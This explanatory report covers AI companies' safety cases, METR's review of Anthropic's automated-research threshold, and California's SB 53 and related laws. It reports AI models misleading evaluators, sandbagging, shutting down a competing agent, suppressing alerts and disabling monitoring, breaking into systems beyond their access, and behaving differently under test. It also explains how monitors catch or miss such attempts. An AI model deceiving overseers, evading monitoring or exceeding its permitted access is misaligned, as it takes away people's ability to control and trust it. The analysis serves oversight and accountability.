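The risk is low if any one of these factors is low enough. Anthropic can't say that known misalignment is unlikely to exist, so it argues that the harm would be small and that its staff would probably stop it. Pervasive misalignment could do enormous harm, so the argument that its risk is low depends mostly on it being very unlikely.

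The table lists the eight claims. The last column is an assessment of what kind of support each mainly has.

| Claim | What Anthropic concludes | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Track record |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Track record and tests, with some judgement |
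| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment is low | The same evidence, with more judgement |
| 5 | Staff are likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Tests of monitoring, and judgement |
| 6 | They are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment | Judgement |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the danger well enough | Judgement |
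| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Judgement |

Claim 1 supports most of the others. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability of its models to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate and control them. Elsewhere, Anthropic often reasons that a problem is unlikely because nobody has seen it, which is a good inference only if the models couldn't have hidden the problem.

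Anthropic has many examples of bad behaviour to consider when assessing claim 2. In controlled tests, Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get round the limits of its environment and shut down a competing agent, according to *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* on the Japanese trade site ITmedia. Anthropic considers this worrying but not catastrophic, because the models seemed to be trying too hard to complete a task rather than pursuing a larger aim. It concedes that deliberately poor work is inherently hard to detect. It also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions at Britain's AI Security Institute.

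Claim 3 rests on four arguments. First, earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe and pervasive misalignment. Second, when researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. Third, the present models' training was somewhat unlikely to produce misalignment that would surface only after deployment. Fourth, Anthropic's alignment assessment, a broad set of behavioural tests, would probably have found some sign of it. Anthropic became less confident in the second argument after the Hugging Face incident.

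Each of these arguments is meant to show at most that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are meant to show that it is "very unlikely". This reasoning can be sound if the arguments could fail only for separate reasons. But the first and last would both fail if, contrary to claim 1, a model was good at hiding misalignment.

Claim 4 relies on the same evidence but is harder to support, because a fault that appears only in rare situations is easier to miss. Anthropic partly compensates by arguing that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. This argument is reasonable today but will weaken as models improve.

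For most threats inside the company, claim 5 depends on four steps. A misaligned model would probably make more than one attempt, some attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. Even a mediocre monitor is useful when attempts are repeated, because one with only a 20% chance of catching each attempt has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of catching at least one of ten.

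With a single attempt, the chance is still 20%. Anthropic therefore argues separately about irreversible threats, such as a model copying its weights to outside computers, where one success might be enough. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of detection, which is false if a model finds a blind spot and keeps using it.

The last three claims have the least evidence behind them. Claim 7 is essentially that Anthropic tried hard to think of dangerous pathways and these are the ones it found. Claim 8 relies on the difficulty of secretly corrupting a model's training and on the lack of an obvious motive. Both may well be right, but tests can do little to confirm them.

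Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached a rating of "very low, but not fully negligible". The increase is mild evidence that the method can produce unwelcome results, because a company that wanted only reassurance would not have raised its own rating. Anthropic's current policy does not tie an automatic pause to the rating, so it is unclear how high the rating would have to go before the company stopped anything.

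### How far to trust such an argument

Models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which weakens any safety case that relies on tests of behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found this in some scenarios and thinks it may happen more consistently than researchers believe. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, quotes Anthropic's statement in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". More realistic tests help, but the tools for measuring models' awareness of being tested are imperfect. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track this awareness during training and to set thresholds that stop a run.

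A more general problem is that several safeguards can fail for the same reason. Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model is both misaligned and very good at concealment. In that case it will certainly attempt something dangerous, and containment and monitoring will each fail half the time. This possibility alone adds a 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 chance that all three safeguards fail, two and a half times the original estimate.

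The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a safety case needs to address common causes of failure directly. More layers of protection add little if the same skill defeats them all. This is why claim 1 matters so much to Anthropic's argument, and why it would be worrying if models' written reasoning became less useful to monitors.

A company that writes a safety case also has an interest in its conclusion. Anthropic chose the pathways, ran most of the tests and decided what "low" means. It included Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent when the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted. The people who write such documents may also have doubts. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and argued that the industry must look beyond specific rules to its culture. Zvi, in *The Safety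 Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game a rule will succeed.

Even so, a written argument is much easier to criticise than a decision given without reasons. Readers of Anthropic's report can see that its argument depends mostly on claim 1 and that claims 6 to 8 are largely judgement. Anthropic also lists its main doubts, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that these may change suddenly with scale. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi says he was sceptical of these reports at first but now considers them valuable, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

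Reviewers can also get an argument changed. After reviewing the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could compare them.

METR also reviewed the August misalignment argument. According to Zvi, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. These judgments are compatible, since an outside reviewer may have other reasons to believe the conclusion. But a safety case is supposed to justify its conclusion on its own, and a future model may be dangerous enough that reviewers no longer have other reasons to rely on.

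The review was also limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't discover that a test was badly run or that the company left out an awkward result. Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews.

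## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

METR had much deeper access when it examined another part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers how much the company's models speed up the development of their successors. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. Two weeks later, news outlets reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy.

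In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how automated research could outpace safety checks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If a company hands much of its coding and experiments to a model, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work. Each round is then shorter than the last, which leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next.

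A developer that tests its models every three months and needs four months to build safeguards has to set its alert well below the capability threshold. For a threshold of 40-hour tasks, the alert needs to be at about 12 hours if capability doubles every four months, or about three and a half hours if it doubles every two months.

Anthropic's policy also warns that by this stage, models may be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and may be good at manipulating evidence. People would then rely on models to find out whether the models were under control.

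### What counts as crossing the threshold

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets the threshold at AI systems that could take over all the work of large, first-rate research teams, or "dramatically accelerate" it. The threshold applies to fields, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research.

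Either of two findings meets Anthropic's threshold. The first is that the models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research rather than to more staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

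Anthropic compares its progress with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. The second baseline must cover at least three generations of models, so that one unusually good release can't set it.

In 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds. The lower was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The higher was two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, within one year. Anthropic estimated that average at roughly 35-fold growth a year in effective training compute, so the higher threshold meant growth of about 1,000-fold (35²). The current policy uses ninefold growth as an example baseline, which makes double the rate 81-fold (9²). If the real baseline is anywhere near that example, the current threshold is much easier to reach than the old one. The current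 policy has no lower threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add one.

### Why a doubling is hard to recognise

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, the ninefold yearly growth consists of threefold growth in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

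Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, carries this reasoning further. She works at METR but was not involved in its assessment and gives her own opinion. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI doesn't directly give them more of it. Suppose that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so that

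rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also make the easiest improvements first, and they run out of them sooner when they work faster. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that effective labour must rise roughly tenfold, but she calls this figure very uncertain.

Her formula assumes that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it can't, faster coding helps much less. A researcher who spends half of her time writing code, and can't replace the other half with more code, would at most double her output even if the code appeared instantly. The amount of code written is therefore a poor measure of progress. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that research progress need not grow in proportion to the amount of code. If code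 became easier to produce, a company might test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

The baseline is also a problem, because nobody has a record of how fast Anthropic would have developed its models without AI. Researchers can only compare the present with the past, when the company also had fewer staff and less computing power. This comparison understates AI's contribution if AI was already helping during the baseline period, and overstates the acceleration if the company happened to progress slowly then.

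### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's own index avoids the baseline problem by rating how much of the company's AI research and engineering Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

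The index measures who does the work, but not how much faster it goes. If Claude leads on the routine quarter of the research, overall progress may hardly speed up. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Lenient grading could inflate both figures, though it would have to have become far more lenient within six months to explain the whole increase.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor that checks actions before they happen reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. Human control of this research therefore depends almost entirely on whether automated monitors select the right cases for review.

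### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the February Risk Report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's argument for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR reached the same conclusion partly because its own tests had shown that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do the research.

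For the next review, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and internal analyses. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

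The main public evidence is a comparison over time of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic has three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these models show that the faster growth in capability was not just a single jump with Claude Mythos, as one could argue from the public models alone. He also reports that including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in a recent system card, to about 1.9. Outsiders who track only public releases would have missed some of the acceleration that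 the threshold is meant to detect.

METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

Anthropic's staff gave an even higher estimate. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because hers rests on a simple model and METR itself had warned in May that people answer such surveys unreliably.

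Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They also saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But they had changed their minds about particular bottlenecks several times as new information came in, and they weren't confident in that finding.

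The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR acknowledged progress on messier work might be slower. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is large. He cites OpenAI's internal records, which show that from June to October the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations implied. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable data, so it can't refute METR's estimate. It is still a good reason not to assume that doubling benchmark progress doubles progress in research ability.

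### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can see the benchmark trend but not most of the case for attributing it to AI, and they need both to judge whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

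Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what caused the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is serious, though it is also convenient for Anthropic. The company could still show the full text privately to a second reviewer or a government, who could then check METR's reasoning.

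METR is also less independent than a conventional auditor. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that an organisation in this position can hold Anthropic in check, though here METR did publicly disagree with the company on an important point.

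### Two verdicts on the same figures

The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

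METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

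These positions are compatible because a company can make two years of progress in one while people still direct the research. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The doubling is a warning that more dangerous changes may follow quickly.

The disagreement about the threshold is more about how to read the rule than about the data. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would have made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. But the policy requires only that it be plausible that a doubling is substantially due to automation. Cotra concluded from that wording and METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

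The burden of proof has also changed. Anthropic's 2024 rules required showing that a model was well short of the threshold. An estimate just below two, with a plausible chance that the true value was higher than two, would not have shown that. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it is. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a company can put off that determination for months without misstating anything.

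### From "may imminently meet" to "has met"

In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the S-1 registration statement for its stock market flotation that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. By 10 November, the wording had changed to "has met", according to the research-administration organisation CASRAI, as cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

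Techkoll also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic announced the activation of part of its policy just before its IPO. Techkoll's article is AI-written and does not specify which part, but the S-1 wording suggests it was the threshold for automated research.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private Risk Report | Central estimate just below 2, possibly above it |
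| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| First week of November | S-1 | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 |
| By 10 November | Revised S-1 | "has met" the threshold |

No single event in this sequence looks like the moment Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR thinks the company may already have crossed it by July, about four months before it said so. During those months, Anthropic finished training two more models, each of which could help with the research. If METR is right, safeguards that began only when the company declared a crossing would have begun after both models were trained.

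The delay had limited practical effect because crossing the threshold triggers few new duties under the policy. Much of Anthropic's own plan was already on its Roadmap, including the security research, the central records and the search for jailbreaks. The plan also calls for regular alignment assessments and public reports on all of this work, with at least one outside reviewer. Anthropic's models do now count as "highly capable" under the policy, so the external review rule and the promises to delay apply, although those promises still don't cover situations where a careless rival is close behind.

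Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding at this threshold, but it does not promise to follow them if other companies do not. They include protection against state-backed theft and controls strict enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its latest model from November to at least January. His reason, as quoted in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and the report does not connect the delay to the threshold. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though one day's trading is only weak evidence against the fear that investors would punish a company for slowing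 down.

### The charge of hypocrisy

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, condemned Anthropic on 18 November for racing towards AI that can build itself. The signatories, who included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, also called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

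METR's findings support part of this charge. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models while his own company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But a company trying to hide its speed would probably not have invited METR in and let it publish that result.

Amodei gives the company's general answer to such critics in his essay announcing the delay. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes it can be built safely. He does want the industry to slow down, and calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

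The delay applies to pretraining, however, and the Associated Press report mentions no limit on using existing models for research in the meantime. If Anthropic keeps using its internal models for research, it may have better algorithms by January and recover some of the lost time. Some proposals would close this gap with a waiting period before developers may use a new model to help build the next one.

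## Laws that make companies write and follow safety frameworks

A company that breaks a voluntary safety framework usually risks only criticism. California added the risk of a fine in January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect.

California's law leaves most of the content of a safety framework to the company that writes it. Each large developer must decide for itself how good at biology a model must be before it counts as dangerous, and what safeguards the model then needs. The developer must publish those decisions and act on them, report serious incidents, and tell the truth about the risks. New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed broadly similar laws.

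This approach lets a legislature act before scientists agree on where to set the thresholds. But it makes a company's legal duties depend partly on how much the company chose to promise.

### What SB 53 requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, which might require another law.

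A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That is a twentieth of the number of deaths in the British definition of catastrophe. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
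- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The second item leaves a gap for attacks with human oversight. If a hacker directs a model step by step to take down a power grid, the attack may fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the danger that a model used internally might evade oversight. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. For example, it must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could arguably comply by writing that it consults them when it sees fit. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier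 draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols, but the final law has no such requirement.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside involvement, which it can do in a system card. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

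Under SB 53, a company may change its framework at any time without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. xAI did not clearly explain why it dropped its cyber thresholds in August 2025. SB 53 would have required it to give a reason.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The fine won't deter a company with a valuable model to launch, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

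Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that they were punished partly because of a protected report, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who finds a problem by chance, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

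### Which incidents count

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm: theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth kind, in which a model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, requires no injury. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

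The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 almost certainly did not fit the first three descriptions, since the damage was modest and nobody is known to have been hurt. It might have fitted the fourth, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and the agents worked around its controls. But OpenAI could reasonably dispute that the agents deceived anyone, or that a catastrophe became more likely.

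A later discovery is a closer match. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even then, the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow for a state that wants to learn from near misses. According to the state's complaint, as reported in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed fewer cases. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 may have required it to report few or none of them.

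### What Europe, New York and Illinois add

The EU's AI Act covers more models and gives the regulator more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a Code of Practice. The code's safety and security chapter asks them to define risk tiers, set criteria for the risk they will accept and submit a report on each model.

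OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both the European code and SB 53. Under the framework, OpenAI must record in a report why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold, which is close to a safety case. If a serious incident undermines the reasoning, OpenAI must reassess the risk and update the report as appropriate.

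Otherwise, OpenAI decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception could matter a good deal when releases are as close together as OpenAI had planned for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, require providers to restrict them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The power to restrict a model matters even more, because SB 53 lets California punish a developer for breaking its own framework but not stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

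The other two states stay closer to California's model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California left out of SB 53.

### California's rules for auditors

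In September 2026, California added two laws about who may audit AI companies. Neither requires a company to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The first, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state AI laws, starting in 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take on an audit in which they have a financial interest that could impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past year, worked at the company and was responsible for what is being audited. The audit report must describe the audit's limits and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

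The second, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. A group called Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and technology trade associations opposed it. Companies have one incentive to use these auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq considers that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

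That incentive would be strongest for companies that expect lawsuits, but weak for any that expect an audit to find serious problems, because the report could help the people suing them.

Governor Gavin Newsom has since moved up some of the deadlines by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

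### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to choose carefully which document counts as that framework. OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework describes its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53.

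| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, all four kinds of weapon of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
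| If the risk is too high | OpenAI needs stronger safeguards before release and, at the Critical level, must halt development until it has specified adequate ones | OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk sufficiently |
| If a rival is careless | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under certain conditions | No equivalent clause |

The legal document is stronger than the voluntary framework in some ways. It covers smaller harms and more kinds of risk, and it leaves out the exception for careless rivals. But it doesn't include a duty to halt development, which is the voluntary framework's most demanding promise. Even reaching its top tier for cyberattacks, which describes nearly the same abilities as the voluntary framework's Critical level, doesn't trigger a halt.

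The additional risks also come with few specific duties. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and does not define separate tiers for it. It does define tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if its impact is broadly equivalent to that of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks, and it can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. But OpenAI says the loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and it doesn't attach particular safeguards to any of them.

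If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, it would probably not violate its duty under SB 53 to follow its designated framework. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements made outside the designated framework. A company that claimed to be following its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore be liable, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The company could avoid that liability by openly dropping the promise.

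Anthropic made a similar split when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, it revised the voluntary document to remove its promise to pause.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep voluntary goals and legal commitments in separate documents. If they risked fines for every ambitious goal they published, their lawyers would advise them to stop publishing such goals, and outsiders would lose a way to judge how companies think about the most serious dangers. But readers need to know which promises a regulator can enforce. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it makes deployment decisions, without saying whether that detail is part of the legal commitment.

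### Enforcement so far

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment at that level, and the group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

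The accusation illustrates a problem with enforcing rules that companies write themselves. A company can interpret an ambiguous sentence in the way that suits it, and an outsider will struggle to prove that it meant something else. OpenAI published its legal framework three months later. Anyone making the same complaint about a new model would now also have to show that the missing safeguards were part of that framework, or that OpenAI had misled the public about them.

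California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. But according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, come from much older parts of California law. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and that its practices endangered the public. The incidents he cites include one in June, when OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

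Bonta can ask for more under the older laws than under SB 53, which allows only civil penalties against a developer that breaks its framework. He wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. That is far less than $1 million, but a court can also order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the state can use both SB 53 and the older laws.

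According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit's central allegation is that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, even though it knew they were dangerous. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is partly fair, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into systems they should not have entered, but it doesn't answer the central allegation. No court has ruled on any of this.

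### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose one company promises in its framework that no more than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. Tests then show that 3% of attempts succeed against each company's model. The models are equally safe, but only the first company has clearly broken its framework and risks a fine. A lawyer trying to limit a company's legal risk would therefore recommend the second wording.

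Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summarized what SB 53 requires of companies as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He was criticizing OpenAI for allegedly failing to do even that, but his summary is also a fair criticism of the law. Companies were already writing vague frameworks when they faced no fines.

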